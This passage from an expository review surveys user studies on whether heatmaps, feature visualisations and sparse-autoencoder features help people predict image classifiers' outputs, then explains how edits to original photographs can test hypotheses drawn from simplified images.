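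Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps fail on the foxes because they show which regions the network uses but not what it detects there. A heatmap that highlights the ears is little help if both foxes have similar ears and the network responds to some detail of their shape. They found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This is probably the best argument for simplified images, which can keep the outline of an ear and drop its fur, though the study tested only heatmaps.

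Evidence on synthesised images is less encouraging. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, studied images generated to activate one unit of a network as strongly as possible. Supporters argue that these images isolate what causes the unit to respond. If so, people who see them should be able to predict how covering part of a photograph changes the unit's response. Participants saw nine reference images for a unit, followed by two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different place. They had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

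| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Synthesised | 67% |
| Photographs that strongly activate the unit | 67% |
| Both kinds | 67% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% |
| None | 60% |

Guessing would score 50%, and always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object would score 63%, so the reference images added little. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only slightly higher than the other participants. The blurred photographs resemble a simplified input that keeps only the most important region. However, the experiment concerned single units, and people might find a network's final answer easier to predict.

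Shitole and colleagues found a much larger effect when they showed people how the network responds to several partial pictures. Sixty students chose which of two partly covered photographs would get the higher confidence from the network. Those who saw a diagram with up to three sufficient groups of patches, and the network's remaining confidence when one or more patches were removed, averaged 8.6 correct answers out of 10. Students who saw a single heatmap averaged 5.3 with Grad-CAM and 5.4 with I-GOS, an optimised mask, while guessing would give 5. According to *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), from the same project, the heatmap groups did slightly worse than people with no explanation, perhaps because a single map drew their attention to one region.

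The comparison somewhat favours the diagram, because it lists the results of covering patches and the questions are about covering patches. The combinations in the questions were new, but students could click on an option to highlight related parts of the diagram, and there were only ten photographs. Still, another group, which saw the sufficient regions without the diagram showing the effect of removing patches, scored significantly lower than those with the full diagram. Simplified images may therefore be more useful with a few failed simplifications beside them.

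More recent work suggests that it isn't getting easier to tell what a network responds to. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested six vision transformers with 377 participants. They first split the models' activations into many features using a sparse autoencoder, a network in which only a few features are active at a time. For each feature, participants saw a synthesised image, nine photographs and their heatmaps. Participants then either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph or described the feature in words.

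On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, participants' clicks scored 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images and between 71 and 80 for four newer general-purpose transformers of about the same size. Participants were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, but its click score was the lowest and different people's descriptions of its features agreed least. The scoring treats a RISE heatmap as the truth about where a feature responds. The heatmap is only an approximation, but another attribution method ranked the networks in broadly the same order.

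Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in an older kind of test, in which people see images that strongly and weakly activate a unit and then choose between two new ones. When the researchers replaced the strongly activating images with uninformative ones, accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another because people could still rule out the wrong image. Without a control group, researchers can therefore mistake correct answers reached by elimination for evidence of understanding.

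*VisionLogic* (2025) tests prediction and includes a control group that sees no explanations. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) instead measures plausibility, by asking 65 graduate students whether each map gave them enough information to understand the decision and whether they trusted it. Some researchers now replace participants with language models to save money, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the models can bypass the explanation.

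None of these studies gave people a learned simplification of a whole image, so there is no direct evidence on how well people read one. Scattered pixels were enough for CIFAR-10 networks to classify an image, which shows that even an image that is sufficient for a network can mean nothing to a person. A person's reading of a simplified image remains a hypothesis until it predicts what the network does with other images.

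### Testing the hypothesis on the original image

Oh and Jin distinguish between explanations of how something could work and how it actually works. Their subject is what scientists can learn about the world from a model, but the distinction also applies to the model itself. A simplified image shows how the network could have reached its answer, and edits to the original photograph can help show whether it reached the answer that way.

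The edit should change only the feature in question, and the researcher should decide beforehand what result would count against the hypothesis. If the simplified image of the dog shows a pointed ear, the hypothesis "the ear matters" is too vague, because almost any change in the score would support it. A testable hypothesis is that rounding the tip of the ear will lower the dog score by more than an equally large change to the tail. Recording the raw scores is better than recording only the label.

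One edit is often not enough to show what a score depends on. For the network that looks for an ear or a snout, covering either part alone leaves the score at 1, while covering both lowers it to 0. As with the camel's two humps, the interaction is negative (here −1), so the parts duplicate each other. These edits are still not enough to tell which of the two ways the network calculates the score, and finding out would require looking at its internal activations.

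For the model that adds *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, changing only the distractor, *x*<sub>2</sub>, to 0 shows that the output depends on it. If the distractor had really been 0, *x*<sub>1</sub> would have been 1. Making that second change as well returns the output to 1, which shows that the model uses *x*<sub>2</sub> to cancel the distractor's effect on *x*<sub>1</sub>. To make the second change, the researcher has to know how the features vary together, and must learn this from the data because the simplified image doesn't show it. For photographs, this could mean photographing the same scene in different light.

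Adding the feature to images that lack it also helps. If a network recognises dogs by a leash, pasting a leash into pictures of cats should raise the dog score. Adebayo and colleagues used this kind of test to confirm that their networks had learned the planted shortcuts.

Edited photographs can be out-of-distribution too, so the test should use more than one way of filling the edited region and, where possible, include unedited photographs that differ mainly in the feature. It also needs the random sample and control edits that were missing from the SimpleBits examples. People who saw the simplified images have learned something about the network from them if they can predict the effects of new edits better than people who saw only the photographs.
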